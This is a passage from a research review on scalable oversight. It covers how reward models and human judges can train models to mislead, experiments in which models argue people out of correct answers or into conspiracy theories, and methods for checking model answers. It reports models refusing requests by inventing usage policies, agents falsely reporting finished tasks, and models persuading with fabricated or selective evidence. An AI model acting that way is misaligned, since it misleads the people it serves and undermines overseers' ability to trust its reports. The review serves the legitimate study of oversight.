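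Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run they kept the newer model and the new instructions but withheld the passage as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human judges.

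Wen's team told them that it had left the information out deliberately, because real judges also work with limited information. Many do, but that doesn't explain why the model itself should see so little. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but ordinary training might not have produced those models. In the repaired experiment, the model could apparently earn the reward most easily by answering correctly.

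For scalable oversight, the most important case is a model that has more information than its judge. Neither version of the reading experiment tests this, because the model and the reward model either both had the full passage or both lacked it. The programming experiment comes closer, because the model had the whole problem about two-thirds of the time, while its reward depended on only two simple tests. But a 384-token limit on the model's output may have led it to write dense code that people found hard to read.

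Newer work with model judges suggests that deception can be easier even when nobody withholds information. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used small judges to train models and a stronger judge to check the results. With simple judges, the training score kept rising while the stronger judge's score began to fall. Models trained with judges that reasoned before marking earned high ratings from the stronger judge, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. A person would probably notice this immediately, so this result is better evidence about model judges than about people.

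In theory, human judgement can also reward truthful answers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a judge who has some information of her own and chooses between answers from two models, only one of which has the facts. The uninformed model has a reason to give moderate answers, since these are more likely to fit what the judge already knows. The judge can discourage this by choosing the more extreme answer when both fit. The informed model then does best by answering truthfully. But this requires a judge who thinks about the models' incentives, and a contractor who just picks the better-sounding answer creates different ones.

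Even a model that knows the truth can gain by hiding it if the judge dislikes the right answer. In the mask example, a judge who is convinced that all masks work equally well may reject the true claim however well the model explains it. The judge will more easily accept the false claim because they already believe it.

### Learning honesty from the questions people grade well

The best reply to the argument as a whole is that judges do make mistakes, but a model need not learn to exploit them. If judges are right about most training questions, the model may learn to answer truthfully in general, even when nobody can check.

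A model trained on human judgement could learn to say what is true or to say what the judge will accept. Both rules earn the same reward when the judge is right, but the second earns more when the judge is wrong. A model might still learn the first, perhaps because it is simpler or because earlier training already inclined the model towards it. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation are directly relevant, because they train models on questions people can grade and test them on harder ones.

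Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical. Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people judge writing fairly reliably, so this success is little evidence of how models will do on tasks people judge badly. Developers could instead train a model on a related task with clear results, such as predicting the outcomes of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model may only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. To find out whether it has learned more than that, someone would have to assess the tests it designs, which is the hard task the developers started with.

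### Research done by AI

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about using AI to do AI safety research. In one plan they examine, AI agents study whether the next, more capable model is safe to release, and that model then helps to assess its successor. Each stage produces a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help.

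One reason is the selection effect described above. Developers train AI agents on human approval more heavily than anyone trains human researchers, so the mistakes left in the agents' work should be concentrated among those that reviewers miss. Experiments on reading and programming give this step some support, but they involve much simpler work than research. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that current agents misreport their work. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. This shows that agents make misleading claims, but it does not show that the claims will escape detection, because reviewers can catch many such errors today.

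Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who knows to look for this can fix it in seconds. Bowkis and colleagues worry about clues that only another model would notice, but they rely mostly on argument and haven't measured how often reviewers overlook such mistakes.

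Different agents are also more likely than different people to make the same mistakes. Human researchers share some training and prejudices, but copies of one model share all their weights, and agents trained with the same reward model pick up the same biases. A second agent's approval may therefore be weaker evidence than a second person's. How much weaker is an empirical question that their argument leaves open.

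Finally, people can combine sound evidence wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but share an unnoticed assumption about how models behave. Suppose each paper correctly states that it has a 10% chance of being misleading. The probability that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion if those chances were independent, but it is 10% if the whole risk comes from the shared assumption. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with any of the papers and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

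The arithmetic is certain, but no one knows how closely the errors in real AI research would be correlated. Reading fewer papers would make the correlations easier to track, but someone would have to choose the papers, and letting an agent choose them means trusting its judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake the way physicists did when they dropped the aether after later experiments contradicted it. If an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developers may learn of the error only after they have released the model.

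## How people are argued out of correct answers

A model can also mislead a judge who already had the right answer. For example, someone might solve a probability problem correctly, ask a chatbot to check it, and then believe its fluent explanation of a wrong answer. A harmful reversal is a judge's change from a correct answer to a wrong one after hearing a model, and a beneficial reversal is the opposite. People who consult a model often make beneficial reversals, so whether they end up better off depends on how common each kind is.

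### What reversals do to accuracy

Suppose a share $a$ of judges start with the correct answer. The model argues a share $h$ of them out of it and corrects a share $b$ of the rest. The judges' final accuracy is

$$a(1-h)+(1-a)\,b$$

Suppose 60% of judges start with the correct answer ($a=0.6$), and the model argues 40% of them out of it ($h=0.4$) but corrects 50% of the judges who start out wrong ($b=0.5$). Then 36% of all judges keep a correct answer and 20% gain one, so accuracy falls from 60% to 56%. It falls even though the model corrects people at a higher rate than it misleads them, because more judges started out right than wrong.

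With the same $h$ and $b$, the conversation raises a group's accuracy from 30% to 53% if it starts there, and lowers it from 80% to 58% for a stronger group, so the two end up almost equally accurate. In general, judges become more accurate only if they start below $b/(b+h)$, which is about 56% here. Better judges might be harder to mislead, though, which would give them a lower $h$.

The truth advantage is how much more persuasive arguments for true claims are than arguments for false ones. If the model always argues against the judge's first answer, the truth advantage is $b-h$, or 10 points in this example. Judges can therefore lose accuracy by listening to the model even when the truth advantage is positive.

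### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reversals by asking people for their answers before and after a conversation. They wrote 30 two-option questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Students got about half right.

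Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned the model an answer, told it to argue as persuasively as possible and let it make things up. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It was always right for some participants and always wrong for others, and some experiments included a third group for whom it was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

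Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. This is how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
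| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows are less striking than they look, because those participants were only a little over 20% confident in their first answers, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The last two rows come from the third experiment, which had 420 students and was a much harder test for the adviser. Participants were on average 95% confident in a correct answer and the adviser argued against it, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

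Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still talked 48% of these people out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for an adviser with a perfect record. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The conversation persuaded more people than the adviser's answer alone. When the researchers replaced the conversation with one line naming that answer, the share who switched fell from 42% to 17%, averaged over all conditions.

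The no-feedback condition is the one relevant to scalable oversight. Nobody tells the non-physicist afterwards whether the derivation was right, because anyone who could do that could have judged it in the first place. Familiarity with the subject may not be enough protection either. In the COVID-19 study that the mask example came from, about half of the judges who were initially correct switched to the wrong answer after an adviser argued for it.

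Participants sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable, but they didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, where participants received feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but adopted its answer 61% of the time. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

### When the truth has an advantage

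Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage by pooling 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The model won 81% of the conversations in which it argued for the truth and 71% of those in which it argued for a falsehood.

Almost all of that advantage came from people who were already confident. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 point for someone who started 50% confident and 17 points for someone who started 90% confident. Confidence made people with the right answer harder to mislead, but made people with the wrong answer only slightly harder to correct. However, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A judge who can't follow a physics derivation is also unlikely to be confident about it.

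People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got more questions right at first, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly better. This is some evidence that better judges don't have a much lower $h$, although the participants were mostly students rating their own expertise, and few were advanced in any of the subjects.

Arguing does seem to expose some wrong answers. On one question, GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. It gave up in 54% of those conversations. Across all questions, the models gave up in 8% of conversations when arguing for a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 when arguing for the truth.

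This part of the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as models improve. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, didn't give up once in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough question and several others like it. Human advisers in that experiment won 65% of final conversations when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead was therefore 13 percentage points when arguing for the truth and 30 when arguing for a falsehood. Human advisers who had themselves chosen the right answer won only 26% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood.

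### Judges with money at stake

Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for correct answers, so some may have given in because they had no financial reason to be right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did pay for correct answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their first study had 1,242 participants, most of whom took a ten-question quiz that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

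People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

Claude's dishonest arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and its honest ones raised it by only 12. But the honest arguments had fewer answers to change. Without Claude, about 30% of answers would have been wrong, and its honest arguments corrected about 41% of those. About 70% would have been right, and its dishonest arguments made about 22% of those wrong. (These are net rates estimated from group averages, because the comparison is between groups, not between each person's first and second answers.) By this measure, the honest arguments were nearly twice as persuasive. Even so, with a persuader that was honest half the time,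 people were right about 69% of the time, slightly less often than if they had worked alone.

A second study used DeepSeek v3 and included questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People answered 75.3% of questions correctly on their own, 83.6% with honest persuasion and 57.8% with dishonest persuasion.

Liu and colleagues also found some signs of learning. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate when arguing for correct answers showed no significant decline. People who had held on to a correct answer against Claude's arguments with at least 80% confidence were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. In the study by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, people without feedback didn't learn to discount a bad adviser. The payments or the longer series of questions may explain the difference. But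 the decline Liu and colleagues found was slow, and on that trend Claude would still have won nearly 40% of its arguments for wrong answers on the tenth question.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth. Participants in the first study started at 55 on average, so the experiments measured how far uncertain people move, not how often people abandon a correct answer.

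In that study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. In a second study, the standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in either study, so there was no clear truth advantage on average. There was one among the largest changes in the first study, where 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

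A third study tested a simple safeguard: telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The case for a conspiracy theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the case against still lowered it by 11.0. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often argued against the theory instead, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as before.

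The remaining effect is harder to prevent because the model could still choose true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leave out the context. A judge could check every sentence, find no errors, and still reach that conclusion. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study.

These false beliefs were easy to correct, at least within minutes of forming. After the first study, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But a correction requires someone who knows which claims were false, and there may be no such person in the cases that need scalable oversight.

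The fourth study compared four newer models. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but the other three developers had not done so.

In the same study, participants drafted social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory changed what people said they would post far more than arguments for it did. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

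### Persuasion on political issues

Many political questions have no answer to check against, but people's claims about them can often be checked. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, reports on conversations between 76,977 participants in Britain and 19 models instructed to persuade them. According to The Decoder, a tenfold increase in computing power made the models only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Further training on persuasion had a larger effect. One training method used a reward model to pick the most convincing answers.

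According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, models became less accurate as researchers made them more persuasive. Training on human approval has a similar problem.

There is no agreed answer on the wealth tax, so a model can't argue someone out of the correct one. But if it invents a figure for how much money the tax would raise, and the person changes their mind because of it, the model has misled them about a fact that someone could check.

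The effects may be smaller outside an experiment. A reviewer for Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the participants all lived in the UK, were paid and had a briefing beforehand, conditions unlike those of an ordinary political campaign.

### Which techniques change people's minds?

Researchers have suggested several explanations for how models persuade people of false answers, but the evidence varies a lot. For some techniques, researchers have only counted how often models use them.

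One way to argue people out of a correct answer is to reframe the question. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked models to defend wrong answers. One problem described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and asked whether it follows that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. It does follow, but GPT-4, told to defend the answer "neutral", objected that the conclusion leaves out the boys' clothes. This objection replaces the question of whether the conclusion follows with whether it is a complete summary.

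A model tagged the explanations and found reframing in more than 90% of the ones for problems of this kind. For common-sense questions, it found selective use of evidence in 67–79%. People rated wrong answers as more convincing after reading the explanations. The increase was clear for GPT-4 but only slight for two other models. Ajwani and colleagues didn't test which techniques caused the increase, or whether explanations of correct answers use them just as often.

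The evidence on flattery is a little stronger. Jones and colleagues used a model to tag persuasion techniques in all 3,563 conversations. The adviser's odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered the participant, after adjusting for how the participant had opened. Misleading statements were also associated with success, though the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Appeals to authority were associated with failure. These associations don't prove that flattery caused people to change their minds, and flattery clearly isn't essential. GPT-5 persuaded most people even though it flattered them in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

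The evidence on confident tone is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than human persuaders did, and that people complied more with persuaders who used them. These words statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of nearly 8 points. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how the detail and confidence of an AI response affect people's beliefs. In the study, 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading a response with either little or a lot of detail, and low, medium or high confidence. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses shifted how strongly people held a belief but made fewer of them switch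 sides. A model that sounds careful and gives many specifics may therefore be more dangerous than one that always sounds certain.

The same experiment also supports the idea that models persuade by supplying many specific claims. In the first three conspiracy studies, GPT-4o made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation that were directly relevant to the theory, more than most people could look up while chatting. People who do look things up may search mainly for support for what they already think. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that models are effective because they produce dense streams of information, whether or not the information is true. Length alone probably isn't enough, because in the quiz study the number of words no longer predicted compliance once Liu and colleagues accounted for other features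 of the text.

### What happens in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people and often let it invent evidence. The results show what a model can do if someone uses it to mislead, or if training has taught it to win people over regardless of the truth. They don't show how often an ordinary chatbot misleads its users. Without such instructions, a model usually argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so most cases where it argues someone out of a correct answer should come from its own mistakes.

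How much this matters depends mainly on how often the model is right. As a rough illustration, suppose the model persuades people who disagree with it at the pooled rates from Jones and colleagues, 81% when its answer is true and 71% when it is false. Suppose also that people who already agree with the model keep their answers, and that the model is equally accurate whether or not the judge is right. Judges who start at 60% accuracy then rise to about 85% if the model is right 90% of the time, and fall to about 55% if it is right half the time. An average user asking an accurate model everyday questions should therefore benefit, but someone judging a derivation at the edge of the model's ability may not.

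*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found a similar benefit in practice. Participants answered questions, read a model's analysis and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and even the worst model's rate of harmful persuasion was only 6.6%. In 59% of cases, people didn't change their beliefs.

People also often discount advice that conflicts with their own view. Earlier research on human advisers found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice. People can also find an adviser convincing without acting on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more convincing than the human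 advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three groups.

A model's mistakes can do a lot of harm even when it has not been told to persuade anyone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some could consult the model Step 3.5 Flash, which was told only to answer briefly. The researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

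When nothing was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the model and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with access to the model. People also admitted far less often that they didn't know, and the share of questions they left unanswered in the first experiment fell from 36% to 6%.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't ask for an answer before showing the advice, so they couldn't observe reversals directly. But the formula gives a minimum. If the two groups would otherwise have done equally well, the drop in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% means that at least two-thirds of the answers that would have been correct were lost. Some of these people may have asked the model first and never formed an answer of their own.

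These experiments measure how people respond when a model is wrong and they cannot easily tell, so the figures are little evidence of how often people encounter such errors. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the film questions correctly, though every model the researchers tried failed on the hardest one.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. When participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the model less often and got 14–17% of the questions right, but people with the same incentives and no access to the model got 27–33% right.

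## Relying on the model, and helping the judge to check it

A judge who can't check an answer can still consider how much to trust its source, as people do when they see a doctor or a mechanic. Philosophers were studying this problem long before chatbots existed.

### When can a novice trust an expert?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't become an expert in time. The novice could still look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their biases and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is a model.

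A novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are. Models write fluently about almost anything, including falsehoods, so their style reveals very little about what they know. A model arguing alone also has no opponent to raise the objections it can't answer.

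Agreement among experts counts only if their opinions are partly independent. Let $X$ and $Y$ mean that two experts endorse a claim $H$. On hearing both, the novice should multiply the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the second fraction is 1 and the extra endorsement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. The same holds if the second expert sometimes disagrees, but is just as likely to agree with the first expert when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

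Suppose a novice thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and each of two models endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the probability to 80%, and two independent endorsements raise it to 94%. But if the second model endorses 95% of the true claims and 80% of the false claims that the first endorsed, two endorsements raise it to only 83%. Since models are likely to share errors, asking a second model may help less than it seems to.

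A model's closest equivalent to a credential is its score on an exam. When a person passes a medical exam, examiners can assume that the person has many related abilities the exam didn't test. That assumption is riskier for a model, which may have seen the questions in training. The answer key may also be wrong.

As an example of bias, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the papers funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by nonprofits. Models aren't paid, but training on human approval can bias them too. Most chatbots are trained this way, so this bias rarely gives a novice a reason to prefer one to another. Goldman thought that a bias shared by a whole field was especially hard for outsiders to detect.

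He thought track records were possibly the best evidence. In 2001, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy.

Track records work better as evidence for models than for people, because a developer can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers. But a track record covers only questions that somebody could eventually check. A model that has solved many textbook problems may still fail on a new physics derivation. For the wealth tax, a track record can include revenue forecasts but not judgments about whether the tax is fair.

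### Testing an oversight method

Even when a model has an excellent track record, a judge can't tell from that record which answers are wrong. The judge needs a way to check individual answers, and researchers need a way to test whether the checking works.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the model to produce the best answers they can, without help from the experts. The experts then mark the answers. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, except that experts can check their answers afterwards.

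Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. One task was MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other was QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading a whole story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts.

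| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning first (best of 20 attempts) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They reported learning to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so that the model couldn't match its answer to earlier ones. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

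The experiment was small and in some ways easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which could help them learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of the ten participants because, without help, they did far better than the others. The rest were often too confident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

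Any test of this kind needs someone who knows the answers. It can show that a method helps non-experts catch up with experts, but researchers have to assume that the method will still work on questions beyond the experts' own ability. Novices make the same kind of assumption when they trust a track record.

### The deference baseline

Beating an unassisted person is also too easy a test if the model is usually right, because the judge could pass it by accepting everything the model says. The judge's accuracy would then be the deference baseline, and a method that scores below it has made the judge's verdicts worse.

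Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 85% of the time. A judge uses a checking method that catches half of the model's errors but also rejects 10% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge keeps 76.5 of the 85 right ones and corrects 7.5 of the 15 wrong ones. The judge is therefore right 84% of the time, compared with 85% for someone who accepted every answer.

In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, and the method catches a share $c$ of its errors and rejects a share $r$ of its right answers, the judge's accuracy is

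$$p(1-r)+(1-p)\,c$$

This beats deference only if $c/r > p/(1-p)$. The method in the example catches errors at five times the rate at which it rejects right answers. It raises accuracy from 75% to 80% with a weaker model, but lowers it from 95% to 88% with a stronger one. A successful experiment with a weak model may therefore be little evidence that the method will help with a strong one.

Checking has benefits besides accuracy, though. In the example, it halves the number of wrong answers the judge accepts, and about 91% of the accepted answers are right. If rejected answers go to an expert instead of being replaced with the other option, checking could be well worthwhile. Deference is also useless for training, because a judge who accepts every answer gives them all the same mark.

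### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspected that simple deference to the model explained part of Bowman's result. They went back to the transcripts and found that people who got an MMLU question right had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who got it wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people hadn't used the model. They suggested that participants had often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

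A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the other questions would score about 57%, the same as Bowman's participants without help. If they accepted the model's answers on those other questions, and the model was right on 57% of them, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that the participants scored with the model's help.

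The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard, and better prompting could make it more accurate. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't prove that talking to the model was useless. But this strategy can't provide oversight, because when people don't know the answer, they are right exactly as often as the model is. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories, where participants had little knowledge of their own.

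They then ran two experiments in which deferring to the model would be hard to beat. The questions had two options and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In both experiments the model was right 75% of the time.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. They got 55% right on their own and 69% after the conversation, significantly worse than the model. A group that first read the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. This group did better than the other on the questions the model got wrong, but that comparison was exploratory and the gain didn't produce a clear overall benefit.

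*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, examined how people overcame the model's errors. Each participant had exactly one question that the model initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants did not accept roughly 18% of the model's right answers. At that rate, they would have needed to correct about 54% of its errors to be as accurate as if they had always accepted its initial answers.

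People had far more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read an answer from GPT-4 and estimated again. They knew these answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received, for each answer, six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check it.

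The group with the research questions got 73% right and the group without them got 74%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Participants did around 1,700 hours of research in total, if everyone used the full 20 minutes.

Research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

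This isn't always a mistake, because finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right if the search would often expose a wrong one. But someone who weighed the evidence properly would lose confidence in wrong answers on average, because searches that found a problem would count heavily against them. Here, average confidence in the wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing. There were only 12 wrong answers, though, so some of the rise may reflect the particular questions.

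The quality of the help was part of the problem. Experts judged that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the list may also have distracted participants from thinking about the answer itself. The group with the list did significantly worse in the first wave of participants, but not in the second, which had revised instructions and a bonus for correct answers.

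Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general, because they tested only two simple methods on two-option questions with judges who weren't experts. Better methods or more knowledgeable judges might do well. They mainly recommend comparing new methods with deference to a model that chooses its own answer. Many experiments instead use consultancy with randomly assigned answers, where always agreeing gives 50% accuracy. A method can easily beat that baseline and still be worse than trusting the model. At the time of writing, they knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with a leading model arguing for its own answer.

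### Critiques written by models

Unlike a list of research questions, which leaves the judge to find the error, a critique is meant to point it out. One model writes an answer, and a critic, which may be a copy of the same model, describes any flaws it finds. The judge checks each alleged flaw and then grades the answer. Developers can use those grades to train the first model, and can train the critic by rewarding it for flaws that turn out to be real.

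Critiques are meant to help the judge because checking an objection is often easier than finding it. A judge who isn't a physicist might read a derivation many times without noticing that a quantity has the wrong sign. If the critic points out that the final answer is a negative distance, the judge can see the problem without knowing any physics. But if the critic says that an approximation fails at low temperatures, the judge may be no better off.

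In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew what the model should find. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

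Imaginary flaws matter because they make a judge reject right answers, and a good model gives many more right answers than wrong ones. If a critic finds no flaws, the judge may also be wrongly reassured, as Recchia's participants were when their searches turned up nothing.

Researchers therefore need to know whether a critic has found the real error, not just whether it correctly calls an answer wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of questions and solutions for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's description of the error or its location. For some solutions, a model has to find the first error. The programming questions include arguments that correctly conclude a program is faulty but give the wrong reason. These would count as successes if only the verdict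 were scored.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for the first false step in solutions to difficult physics problems. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. Eight models then checked the solutions, with and without being shown the correct answer. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions.

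Without the correct answer, the checkers' balanced accuracy was 64%. This is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing would give 50%. With the correct answer, it rose to 80%. But nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the checkers flagged 30 percentage points more. They showed no sign of improvement on flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The checkers seem to have compared each solution's answer with the correct one instead of reading the reasoning more carefully.

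Yeadon and colleagues confirmed this by giving the checkers false information. When they labelled a flawed solution's wrong answer as correct, the share of these solutions that checkers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when checkers had the true answer. When they supplied a wrong answer alongside a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checkers blamed a sound step in the middle of the reasoning. So a critic can produce a specific, plausible objection just because it expects the answer to be wrong.

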